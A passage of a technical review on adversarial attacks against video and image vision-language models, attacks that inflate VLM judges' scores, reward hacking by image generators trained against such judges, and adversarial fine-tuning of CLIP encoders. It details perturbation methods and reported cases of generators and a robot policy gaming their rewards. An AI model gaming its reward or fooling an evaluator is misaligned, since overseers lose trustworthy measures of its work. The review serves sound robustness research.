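| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0 → 29.3 | 40% | 29.2 → 19.3 | 34% |
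| VideoChat | 60.2 → 26.1 | 57% | 38.9 → 18.7 | 52% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8 → 17.1 | 68% | 31.4 → 10.7 | 66% |

VideoChat and Video-LLaMA lost the most, probably because both reuse BLIP-2's vision components. For these two models, the attack is closer to an attack on their own encoder than to a transfer attack. The other two rows better show how the attack transfers when the encoders differ.

When Huang and colleagues altered only the key frames, the average success rate on MSVD-QA was 32.7%. Copying the perturbations to the other frames raised it to 58.0%. Copying works because consecutive frames are similar. Two more complex methods did less well: moving the perturbation along with the objects reached 42.7%, and blending it between key frames reached 52.6%.

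These success rates, like those in other video studies, count only the share of correct answers that become wrong after the attack and ignore wrong answers that become correct. FMM-Attack, an earlier method that perturbs selected frames, had a success rate of 32.5% against Video-LLaMA on MSRVTT-QA with perturbations computed on Chat-UniVi. Yet Video-LLaMA's accuracy rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.0%. Its answers, or the grades GPT-4o-mini gave them, evidently fluctuate under small changes of any kind. A success rate of 20% or 30% can therefore occur without any loss of accuracy.

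### A network that writes the perturbation

Zhang, Hu and colleagues train a generator, a network that takes in frames and outputs a perturbation for each, so they don't need a separate search for each video. Once trained, it can process 300 frames in one pass and a video of several minutes within seconds. Because it alters every frame, the attack doesn't depend on which frames the victim model uses.

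The training is expensive. It starts with 1.4 million steps on captioned images from the web, continues on questions and answers about images, and ends on frames from real videos. The surrogate is a small model, InternVL2.5-1B, whose weights stay fixed. The generator learns to raise

$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{sem}} + 20\,L_{\text{vis}} + 10\,L_{\text{aux}}$$

$L_{\text{sem}}$ is large when the surrogate gives the correct answer a low probability. $L_{\text{vis}}$ is the squared distance between the encoder's clean and perturbed features, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the same distance between features in an adversarially trained image classifier. The classifier is meant to help the perturbations transfer, as FARE did in the image attacks, but the study did not test this term separately.

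In the last stage of training, each batch contains frames from a single video, which should encourage perturbations that move with the scene. To measure this, Zhang, Hu and colleagues shift each frame's perturbation along with the motion in the video and compare the result with the next frame's perturbation:

$$\text{NFC} = 1 - \frac{\|W(\delta_{t-1}) - \delta_t\|_2}{\|\delta_t\|_2}$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the perturbation of frame $t$ and $W$ is the shift. A perfect match gives 1. CAVALRY-V scored 0.84, random noise −0.53, and an older generator, GCMA, −5.99.

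It is less clear that this consistency makes the attack stronger. X-Transfer, another attack in the comparison, adds one fixed pattern to every frame of every video. The total drop it caused across seven models was about four fifths of the drop CAVALRY-V caused.

The main test was MMBench-Video, a set of open-ended questions about videos between 30 seconds and six minutes long. A language model grades the answers from 0 to 3. The perturbation budget was 16/255. The last three columns show relative changes in individual categories.

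| Model | Overall score | Relative drop | Object recognition | Reading text | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 1.61 → 1.42 | 11.8% | −24% | −5% | −7% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 → 1.59 | 7.6% | −19% | −4% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.45 → 1.25 | 13.8% | −24% | −6% | +1% |
| Aria | 1.60 → 1.50 | 6.3% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 1.58 → 1.45 | 8.2% | −15% | −3% | −15% |
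| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 → 1.39 | 12.6% | −25% | −22% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 → 1.70 | 9.6% | −3% | −20% | −8% |

The average drop is 10%, which is modest for such a large budget. The study's headline figure of 22.8% is the margin by which CAVALRY-V's drop exceeded that of the best rival attack. On a benchmark of still images, the same generator lowered the seven models' scores by 7.6% on average. The two benchmarks use different scoring, but these results show no gap between images and video comparable to the one in the TokRA results.

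All five open models lost far more on recognising objects than on reading text. LLaVA-1.5-7B's results would suggest the opposite, since reading text was among its more fragile skills. The CAVALRY-V perturbations come from a different model and may disturb object features that many encoders share while leaving letters legible. The pattern does not hold for the two commercial models, whose category scores seem to be based on very few questions. Gemini's score for mathematical calculation, for instance, rose from 0.33 to 2.00 under attack.

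Some answers stay correct under attack because the model can give them without the video. In an example from the study, the attack made a model mistake a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat, but the model still correctly explained what a non-Newtonian fluid is. This is only one example, and the common-sense scores offer only some support. They changed by 3% or less for three of the five open models, but LLaVA-Video lost as much on common sense as on object recognition. A better test would be to ask every question without the video, then compare how much the attack affects the questions the model can answer that way and the ones it cannot.

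### Attacking through a public video encoder

Many video models contain an encoder that anyone can download. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, attack that encoder without access to the rest of the model, its task or its training data. Their Transferable Video Attack (TVA) combines three aims. It moves the features of each frame away from their clean values, makes them harder to match with the clean frame they came from, and makes neighbouring frames disagree. For the last aim it raises

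$$L_{\text{TC}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1 - \cos(z_t,\ z_{t+1})\big)$$

where $z_t$ stands for the features of perturbed frame $t$ and $T$ is the number of frames.

Breaking continuity in this way added little. Lu and colleagues measured the contribution of each part of the attack on four action detectors, models that find when an action occurs in a video. With a momentum-based search, the detectors' average precision was 1.42% without the continuity-breaking term and 1.23% with it, compared with about 50% on clean video. Leaving out the matching term instead raised average precision to 9.07%.

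For language models, Lu and colleagues used MVBench, a set of multiple-choice tasks that emphasize change over time, with an attack budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of correct answers that the attack turned wrong on selected tasks.

| Task | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained action | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| Object interaction | 68.0% | 71.9% |
| Action prediction | 61.2% | 73.2% |
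| Object shuffle | 35.8% | 15.6% |
| Action localization | 27.4% | 70.8% |
| Action count | 18.8% | 34.2% |
| Moving direction | 18.0% | 77.2% |
| Object existence | 13.2% | 36.6% |
| Egocentric navigation | 7.7% | 29.6% |

Questions about what someone is doing or will do next are fragile in both models. The other tasks rank differently in each model. For example, moving direction is the most fragile task for LLaVA-NeXT but among the least fragile for Video-LLaVA.

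Guessing probably distorts both the highest and the lowest rates in the table. BSR, a much weaker attack, changed only 36% of LLaVA-NeXT's correct answers on average but 76% on moving direction, almost as many as TVA did. If nearly any perturbation changes an answer, the model was probably guessing. A model that picks the same option whatever the video shows is also guessing, but its answers never change, so it looks robust.

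Averaged over all tasks, TVA changed 42% of correct answers on Video-LLaVA, compared with 30% for the best older attack. On LLaVA-NeXT the margin was only about one point, 52.8% against 51.5%. At 16/255, perturbations computed on the SigLIP encoder changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers about actions and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. The study gives no accuracies or random-noise control for these two models, so the accuracy lost to the attack could be much smaller.

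### Benchmarks

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 1,523 pairs of clean and perturbed videos, with multiple-choice questions about actions, attributes, counting, objects and spatial relations. Performance fell most on counting, by up to 18.1%. Closed models had no clear advantage, and the open InternVL2.5-78B did better than GPT-4o on all but one task. Within a model family, larger models tended to lose less (p = 0.034), although overall performance remained low.

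It is unclear how far that trend extends, because every model was tested on the same precomputed videos. Potter and colleagues used FMM-Attack to compute the perturbations on three surrogate models and kept only videos that fooled at least one of them. In tests by Huang and colleagues, FMM-Attack lowered MSVD-QA accuracy by at most half a point on models it was not computed on. Larger models may therefore be better at resisting a weak attack computed on another model. This does not show that they would resist an attack computed on their own weights, and in the image tests the larger LLaVA-1.5 fell just as low as the smaller one.

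MVTamperBench uses visible edits in place of pixel perturbations. Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *MVTamperBench*, edited about 3,400 videos in five ways, giving some 17,000 clips, and tested 45 models. The edits affect one second in the middle of the video:

- Dropping removes the second.
- Masking covers it with a black rectangle.
- Rotation turns it upside down.
- Substitution replaces it with a piece of another video.
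- Repetition plays it again.

The model has to detect the tampering, which is different from answering a question correctly despite it. A model could miss the second of black video and still describe the rest perfectly.

Detection varied widely between models and types of edit, and larger models did not always do better. In the first version of the benchmark (2024), which covered eight models, InternVL2-8B scored 84.8% overall, ranging from 79.6% on repetition to 92.7% on masking. VILA1.5 scored 44.0% with three billion parameters and 27.5% with thirteen billion. Three other models each scored nearly the same on all five types of edit. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, stayed between 53% and 56%. A black screen looks very different from a repeated second, so such similar scores suggest that the model was hardly responding to the edits.

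VideoHallu tests models on AI-generated videos that break the laws of physics or common sense. It shows how much a model relies on expectations, because a model may fail by describing what usually happens instead of what the video shows. It does not measure adversarial robustness, since nobody searched for inputs that would make a particular model fail. The videos are also not altered copies of clean ones, so the test has no perturbation budget and no matching clean score from which to calculate a drop.

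### Defences

The most relevant evidence on whether ordinary processing removes a video perturbation comes from action detectors, which do not produce text. Lu and colleagues applied random time shifts, frame dropping, smoothing and resampling to videos perturbed by TVA. This raised the four detectors' average precision from about 1% to 13%, compared with about 50% on clean videos. When the attack took these changes into account, precision was 10%. Smoothing and resampling resemble some of the processing a website applies to uploads, but the test did not include video compression. It also used a perturbation budget of 8/255, so it is weak evidence on whether a perturbation of 1/255 would survive.

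There is very little research on adversarial training for video-language models. None of the studies above compares a model before and after such training, so we can't calculate how much of the lost performance it restores. One likely obstacle is compute, since the attack in each training step would have to cover all the sampled frames. It would take less compute to give a video model an image encoder that has already undergone adversarial training, which is possible because many video models process their frames with an image encoder. A simple test would compare the model with its original and new encoders on the same videos and with the same attack budget, recomputing the attack for the new encoder, and then repeat the comparison after compressing the videos.

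## Vision-language models that score images against criteria

Developers also use vision-language models as judges that score images or videos against stated criteria. A typical judge receives a generated image and its prompt, and rates how well they match. Some leaderboards rank image generators by these scores, and developers also use the scores as rewards in training. A wrong score can therefore change a generator's ranking or what a new generator learns.

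### Three ways to produce a score

Suppose someone asks a generator for "a dog on stone steps". The protocol VQAScore puts a single question $q$ to the judge, "Does this figure show a dog on stone steps?", and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$s = \Pr(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\ q)$$

Other protocols split the prompt into small questions. Is there a dog? Are there steps? Are they made of stone? Is the dog on them? The protocol then combines the $n$ results, for instance by averaging them:

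$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

DSG uses only yes/no questions of this kind, while TIFA also uses multiple-choice ones. In a third group of protocols, including VIEScore and T2I-CompBench++, the judge writes a rating, sometimes with reasons, and a program extracts the number from the reply.

A vision-language model acting as a judge should give high scores to images that match the prompt and low scores to images that don't. If the prompt asks for a dog and an invisible perturbation raises the score of a picture without one, the attacker has succeeded and the score has become less accurate. A generator trained on the score can change the whole picture, so the score may rise while the match to the prompt gets worse.

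### Raising the score without changing the content

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested six protocols on 750 images generated by DALL-E 3, with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judges. The attacker had the judge's weights and knew the prompt and protocol, but could change only the image, by at most 8/255. The table shows average scores out of 100 before and after the strongest attack, and how much of the gap to 100 the attack closed.

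| Protocol | Type of score | LLaVA-1.5 | Distance closed | Qwen2.5-VL | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | Probability of "Yes" | 63.0 → 98.6 | 96% | 75.4 → 89.0 | 55% |
| DSG | Small questions | 87.4 → 98.1 | 85% | 82.4 → 96.6 | 81% |
| TIFA | Small questions | 84.8 → 94.0 | 60% | 87.8 → 96.6 | 72% |
| VIEScore | Written rating | 89.2 → 89.9 | 7% | 82.0 → 93.2 | 62% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Written rating | 84.3 → 88.3 | 26% | 83.4 → 94.6 | 67% |
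| "Fooling" | Written rating | 84.8 → 88.3 | 23% | 81.0 → 94.0 | 68% |

Gaussian noise changed each of these averages by less than one point, so the rises are specific to the attack. An average of 98.6 means that fewer than 3% of the images can have a VQAScore below 50, which leaves the judge little room to separate good images from bad ones. The averages do not show how many of the raised scores are wrong, because some of the images did match their prompts.

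The points gained are hard to compare because the protocols start from different scores. TIFA gained the fewest points on Qwen2.5-VL, but it could have gained only 12. Limited room for improvement doesn't explain VIEScore's small gain on LLaVA, where it gained 0.7 of nearly 11 possible points, while DSG gained almost 11 of under 13.

LLaVA's written ratings may depend very little on the image, which would make them hard to manipulate but also of little use for evaluating images. Its average VIEScore stayed between 88.9 and 89.9 under all ten manipulations in the study. Blurring the images lowered Qwen2.5-VL's three written ratings by 7 to 12 points but changed LLaVA's by less than one.

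On LLaVA, the single question (VQAScore) is the most vulnerable to the attack, followed by the small questions (DSG) and the written ratings (VIEScore and T2I-CompBench++). Qwen2.5-VL does not show this order, and there the attack closes the smallest share of the gap on VQAScore. The attack is also better suited to VQAScore and DSG, because it pushes the judge towards answering "Yes" to questions in their style. A second part of the attack, meant to raise written ratings too, moves the judge's internal state towards the one that high-scoring images produce. On LLaVA, this part added less than half a point to VIEScore and to T2I-CompBench++. When Wang and colleagues targeted the reply "100.0" instead of "Yes" on LLaVA, these two scores rose no further than under the main attack.

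The same perturbations also raised the scores of larger models in the same families, by 4 to 11 points for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by 1 to 13 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Wang and colleagues also write that the perturbations, computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, deceived GPT-5. GPT-5's scores rose by 0.22 points on VIEScore, 0.70 on T2I-CompBench++ and 0.02 on "Fooling". Plain noise had moved Qwen2.5-VL's scores by up to 0.8 points, and the GPT-5 test had no noise control. A weaker attack in the same test lowered one of GPT-5's scores by 2.3 points. Gains this small are not good evidence of transfer. They also don't show that GPT-5 is a robust judge, since ordinary image attacks transfer to closed models much better when they use several surrogates and a larger budget.

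Simple image processing reduced the attack's gain on the one combination tested, VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL. JPEG compression cut the gain from 13.6 points to 11.7, random cropping to 4.5, and cleaning the image with a diffusion model to 3.9. When the attacker planned for such processing, the gain was 12.4 points after cropping and 16.1 after compression. The attack also made models that judge image safety rate many unsafe images as safer.

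### Picking the best of sixteen

Generating many images and keeping the one with the highest score is enough to find a judge's mistakes, without computing a perturbation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 16 images for each of 398 prompts. One vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked the best image for each prompt using a VQAScore-style question, and another, Qwen3-VL-8B, then judged the pick.

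Human labelers marked 70.4% of the picks as correct, but the judge passed 77.1%. The gap was much smaller on single images from a version of the generator trained by reinforcement learning, where people accepted 75.9% and the judge passed 76.6%. The gap was larger for the picks because the judge passed 34.7% of the 118 wrong picks, compared with 18.8% of the 96 wrong images from the trained generator.

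Bhatnagar's explanation is that a similar model had ranked each wrong pick above 15 other images, so the pick's faults tend to be ones that such models fail to detect. Two other vision-language judges, one four times as large, made the same mistake. Part of the gap could still come from the two generators making different kinds of error. Either way, using a different model as the judge does not independently check the first model's selections.

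### Generators trained against a judge

Reinforcement learning takes this selection further. The generator draws several images per prompt, a reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring images more likely. Many reward models learn their score $r$ from human votes between pairs of images:

$$\Pr(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Reward hacking occurs when a reward score rises without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They turned Qwen3.6-27B into a reward model using about five million votes, then trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on the reward model's score. The score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell.

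The table shows how often each trained version beat the original generator, according to two other models. Each row uses the best of five checkpoints, so the table doesn't show the full decline.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference score only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Plus a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Plus a check for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
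| Plus detectors for known exploits | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training on the preference score alone produced no improvement according to one judge and made the model worse according to the other. On a second generator, Ideogram-4, the preference-only version won only 26.6% and 28.5% of comparisons. The judges are also vision-language models, so the human results matter more. On a public leaderboard where users vote without knowing which model made each image, the final version of FLUX.2-dev scored 1202, compared with 1133 for the original.

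Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the model in the third row and found two recurring exploits. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it produced photorealistic images when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They used a vision-language model to detect both faults and cancel any positive preference reward for an image with either one. The overall win rate hardly changed, but more of the wins came from clean text and faithful content. Rewarding the generator for passing the detectors worked much worse, with a win rate of 52.6%, perhaps because this gave it another score to exploit.

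Other reward models have different weaknesses. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained on the preference score HPSv3. When asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the generator added a person, and the image still scored highly. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) also found unrequested people, along with a drift towards animation, the opposite of the drift in FLUX.2-dev. Its reward model was built on an image generator instead of a vision-language model, so the problem is not limited to vision-language judges.

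A reward with two criteria can fail when one is easier to satisfy than the other. In *Trust Your Critic* (2026), an image-editing model was rewarded for following an instruction and for leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. It learned to return the original almost unchanged, which scored well for consistency but did not carry out the instruction. A first correction to the reward improved the edits, but consistency then got worse.

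Such a failure is easier to prove when the true outcome is known. In a robot assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether the robot had succeeded. The robot's reward rose during training, yet it never completed the task, because the model kept reporting success too early. Like a judge of generated images, the model had to check pictures against an instruction.

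### Does training always exploit the judge?

A generator can exploit a reward and still improve on other measures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the small generator Janus-Pro on several rewards separately. One reward, ORM, is a vision-language model that checks whether an image matches its prompt. Training on ORM raised the ORM score but lowered measures of appearance. On an outside benchmark graded by GPT-4o, however, the one-billion-parameter generator's consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.321 and its realism from 0.355 to 0.475.

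The seven-billion-parameter version did worse when trained on HPS, a preference score built on CLIP. Its appearance score rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its scores fell from 0.434 to 0.416 for consistency with the prompt and from 0.547 to 0.475 for realism.

Hong and colleagues traced a fault common to all their rewards to image defects that the reward models miss. They collected 202 pairs of images, each pairing a clean image with one that had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. With ties counted as half, eight existing reward models preferred the clean image 39% to 68% of the time. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, so a generator trained on it would usually not be penalized for such a defect.

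*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) trained a generator to write code that produces short animations. Three vision-language models judged each video by answering 4 to 12 questions about it, and the majority decided the reward. The judges remained reliable, with people agreeing with them on 88.2% of videos before reinforcement learning and 88.7% after it. A generator that writes code has less control over individual pixels, which may make a judge's weaknesses harder to find. The number of questions and judges may also have helped, but the agreement figures cannot separate these causes.

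*RewardDance* (2025) claims that large reward models resist exploitation, noting that their scores still varied late in training. That variation is evidence that the generator did not collapse into making one kind of image, but it doesn't show that the images met their criteria. FLUX.2-dev did exploit a large reward model, one with 27 billion parameters.

### Retraining the reward model

If a generator finds images that fool its reward model, a natural response is to train the reward model on those images. This resembles adversarial training, with the generator taking the place of the pixel attack. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, did this with Stable Diffusion 3 and PickScore, a preference score built on CLIP. Whenever generated images scored higher on average than a set of good reference images, they updated the reward model $R_\phi$ to reduce

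$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R_\phi(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1 - R_\phi(x_g)\big)\big]$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image and $x_g$ a generated one. The update raises the scores of reference images and lowers those of generated images.

The original generator had a PickScore of 21.70. Training raised it to 22.82 with a fixed reward model and to 22.78 with a retrained one. Although the two scores were nearly equal, people preferred the quality of the images from the generator trained with the retrained model in 70% of comparisons. A more common safeguard, a penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point, prevented most of the gain, leaving PickScore at 21.84.

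Adversarial training pairs each altered image with its correct answer, whereas this update labels every generated image as bad, even if it matches its prompt. The reward model therefore learns what the reference images look like rather than which images meet the criterion. The references came from another generator, Qwen-Image, so some of the improvement may come from imitating it. The results also concern only the generator, so they do not show whether the retrained PickScore agrees better with people or would withstand a pixel attack.

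*SHIFT* (2026) also updates the reward model while training a video generator. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, but considers a fully robust reward model impractical because it would need a very capable model and a lot of labelled data. It smooths the reward instead, so that the generator gains less from scores that depend on tiny details.

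Hong and colleagues left their reward models unchanged and added a second judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to look for visible defects. They tuned the prompt on about 200 labelled images. The judge ranked the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs. Adding it to ORM raised the one-billion-parameter generator's realism from 0.475 to 0.560 and its consistency from 0.321 to 0.334. This takes far fewer resources than retraining, but it covers only faults the second judge can detect.

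### Whether video judges notice deliberate damage

A judge can also fail to notice that a video has become worse, even without an attacker or any training pressure. In *SLVMEval*, Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026) damaged five short clips in each of a set of long videos, which averaged 19 minutes. The judge saw the original and damaged versions with a description, and chose the better one on a named aspect. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

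| Aspect | Damage to the clips | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-235B | CLIPScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Replaced with unrelated scenery | 98.9 | 49.7 | 68.6 | 95.0 |
| Aesthetics | Reduced contrast | 90.1 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 96.5 |
| Style | Turned into a cartoon, painting or similar | 88.9 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 95.2 |
| Technical quality | Lowered resolution | 85.8 | 51.9 | 72.3 | 91.8 |
| Colour | Recoloured objects | 84.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 96.8 |
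| Objects | Erased objects | 72.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 86.6 |
| Left and right | Mirrored frames | 59.7 | 51.7 | 55.1 | 88.2 |
| Completeness | Removed clips | 51.3 | 52.6 | 57.4 | 84.7 |
| Order of events | Moved clips | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 86.6 |
| Motion | Frozen clips | 35.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 95.9 |

GPT-5 is good at detecting changes that are visible in a single frame, and slightly better than people at detecting replaced backgrounds. Its accuracy is close to chance on missing clips and on the order of events, and below chance on frozen clips, because it usually chooses the frozen version. A generator trained on these judgements would learn little about the order of events and might be rewarded for producing less motion.

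This is probably partly because GPT-5 saw only the middle frame of each clip, as whole videos were too long for it. Matsuda and colleagues had frozen clips by repeating that same frame, so the frozen and moving versions would often have looked nearly identical to GPT-5. This could explain a result near 50%, but not a preference for the frozen version.

Qwen3-VL's accuracy was near 50% on almost every aspect, including replaced backgrounds, which GPT-5 nearly always caught. When Qwen3-VL first wrote a caption for each video and a language model then compared the captions with the description, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 73.0% on backgrounds and from 55.3% to 72.4% on style. The long video input may therefore have been part of its difficulty.

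The human scores are somewhat inflated, because the test kept only pairs with clearly visible damage. According to the supplement to *SLVMEval*, crowd workers' ratings eliminated 1,767 of the 4,239 original pairs, including about 70% of those with lowered resolution. Accuracy tended to fall as videos got longer, but this trend was not statistically significant.

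## Adversarial fine-tuning of the vision encoder

The most common defence fine-tunes only the vision encoder. Researchers take CLIP out of a model such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, train it further on adversarial images, and put it back. The projector and the language model keep their original weights.

Adversarial fine-tuning of the vision encoder takes little compute. FARE, the retrained CLIP that appears in many of the LLaVA results above, needed two passes over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of training took about 50 hours on four A100 graphics processors. The retrained encoder can then replace the original in any model built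 on the same CLIP.

The projector and the language model were trained on the original encoder's output, so if fine-tuning changes the vectors for an ordinary photograph, the rest of the model may handle them incorrectly. The new encoder therefore has to resist perturbations and otherwise behave like the old one. The methods differ mainly in how their losses implement these two requirements.

### Three losses from before 2025

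TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on class labels, written as phrases such as "A photo of a goldfish". With $\psi$ for CLIP's text encoder, it trains the image encoder $\phi$ so that even an adversarial image matches the phrase for its own class best:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

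Here $z$ is the adversarial version of image $x$, $t_y$ is the phrase for the correct class and $K$ is the number of classes. The loss preserves the match between images and those $K$ class names, but Schlarmann and colleagues point out that it doesn't limit how far images drift from any text beyond ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also note that the loss depends only on the angle between vectors, so training can change an image vector's length freely. CLIP's own classifications don't depend on that length, but the output of LLaVA's projector does.

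FARE (2024) drops the text and uses the original CLIP, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, as a fixed reference:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The unaltered image is itself within the budget, so this maximum can never be smaller than the distance for the clean image. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would reproduce the old one exactly on clean training images. Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that a small distance changes the match with any text $t$ only slightly:

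$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}$$

In practice, FARE's training loss stays above zero. The loss is also computed on the single vector that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which the training affects only indirectly. This may explain part of FARE's drop in clean score.

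Sim-CLIP (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) also works without labels. It passes the clean and the adversarial image through the same encoder and essentially minimises $-\cos(\phi(z), \phi(x))$, with a safeguard against mapping every image to the same vector. This aligns the directions of the two vectors, but it does not fix their lengths or tie them to the original CLIP's vectors.

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores before and after an APGD-Ensemble attack at 4/255. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and the other two are accuracies. The budget after each name is the one used in training.

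| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 77.5 → 1.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 | 74.5 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 → 30.3 | 57.1 → 15.3 | 24.1 → 8.8 | 66.9 → 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 → 31.0 | 71.1 → 17.5 | 31.9 → 9.1 | 71.7 → 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 → 35.3 | 48.6 → 19.5 | 20.7 → 9.3 | 63.2 → 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 → 40.9 | 61.6 → 22.8 | 27.6 → 10.9 | 68.3 → 30.5 |

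FARE's advantage over TeCoA is mostly on clean images. Under attack, FARE clearly leads on COCO captions when both are trained at 4/255, but on VQAv2 the difference is within sampling error. On OpenFlamingo, under the same attack and averaged over the same four datasets, FARE scored 14.3 and TeCoA 13.7.

Sim-CLIP's results are close to FARE's, so the lack of a tie to the original CLIP evidently did little harm. For the version trained at 2/255, *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) lists COCO scores of 111.2 on clean images and 31.8 under an APGD attack at 4/255.

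### The cost on clean images

Training at 4/255 instead of 2/255 increases robustness but lowers clean performance. At 4/255, FARE loses 8% of the original model's clean score on VQAv2, 11% on COCO, 21% on Flickr30k and 26% on TextVQA. TeCoA loses roughly twice as much on each, including 44% on TextVQA. Both also make LLaVA worse at telling whether an object is in an unaltered picture. On POPE, Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of 84.5 with the original CLIP, 80.8 with FARE and 75.9 with TeCoA.

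Classification accuracy can be measured separately on the training classes and on others, and the difference shows that the loss comes from overfitting to the training classes. Nguyen and colleagues report clean accuracies for CLIP ViT-L/14, the type of encoder in LLaVA. TeCoA training at 2/255 raised accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2% but lowered the average over 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 60.0%. On a set of car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 50.1%. FARE, at the same perturbation budget, scored 74.2% on ImageNet, 67.0% on the other datasets and 70.5% on cars.

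On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE's clean accuracy still fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. FARE doesn't use the labels, but it trains only on ImageNet's photographs, so its training does little to preserve the features needed for satellite images. The large loss on TextVQA might have a similar cause, since reading text matters little for ImageNet.

### Captions in place of class names

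A class name covers one object, while a caption can mention its colour, its surroundings and whatever else is in the picture. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, had a vision-language model write a caption of about 50 words for every ImageNet photograph. They then added a caption term to FARE's loss:

$$L = \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(c))/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(c_j))/\tau}}$$

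Here $c$ is the image's caption, the $c_j$ are all the captions in the training batch, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $\lambda$ is 10.

The attack in each training step uses this same loss, so the added term changes which adversarial images the encoder trains on. Waseda and colleagues measured how well attacked images matched their captions. Clean images averaged 0.313, compared with 0.203 after TeCoA's attack, 0.157 after FARE's and 0.091 after their own. TeCoA's attack targets the class name and leaves much of the other content intact, so training against it does less to teach the encoder to preserve that content.

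They also trained a smaller encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, at a budget of 4/255 and tested its classification accuracy at the same budget with AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks for classifiers. On 16 datasets outside ImageNet, average accuracy under attack was 25.8% for the caption method, 22.4% for FARE and 21.8% for TeCoA. Clean accuracy was 51.6%, 50.3% and 43.3%, in the same order. On ImageNet itself, TeCoA was much more accurate under attack than the caption method, at 32.8% against 19.6%. Replacing the captions with class labels while keeping the rest of the loss reduced accuracy under attack on the 16 datasets from 25.8% to 23.3%, so the captions do contribute.

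The evidence on which caption words matter is less clear. Waseda and colleagues conclude that descriptive words help, because accuracy under attack fell to 24.3% when they removed adjectives and adverbs from the captions. But accuracy was 25.6% with captions reduced to nouns, which also lack adjectives, and that is almost as high as with the full captions.

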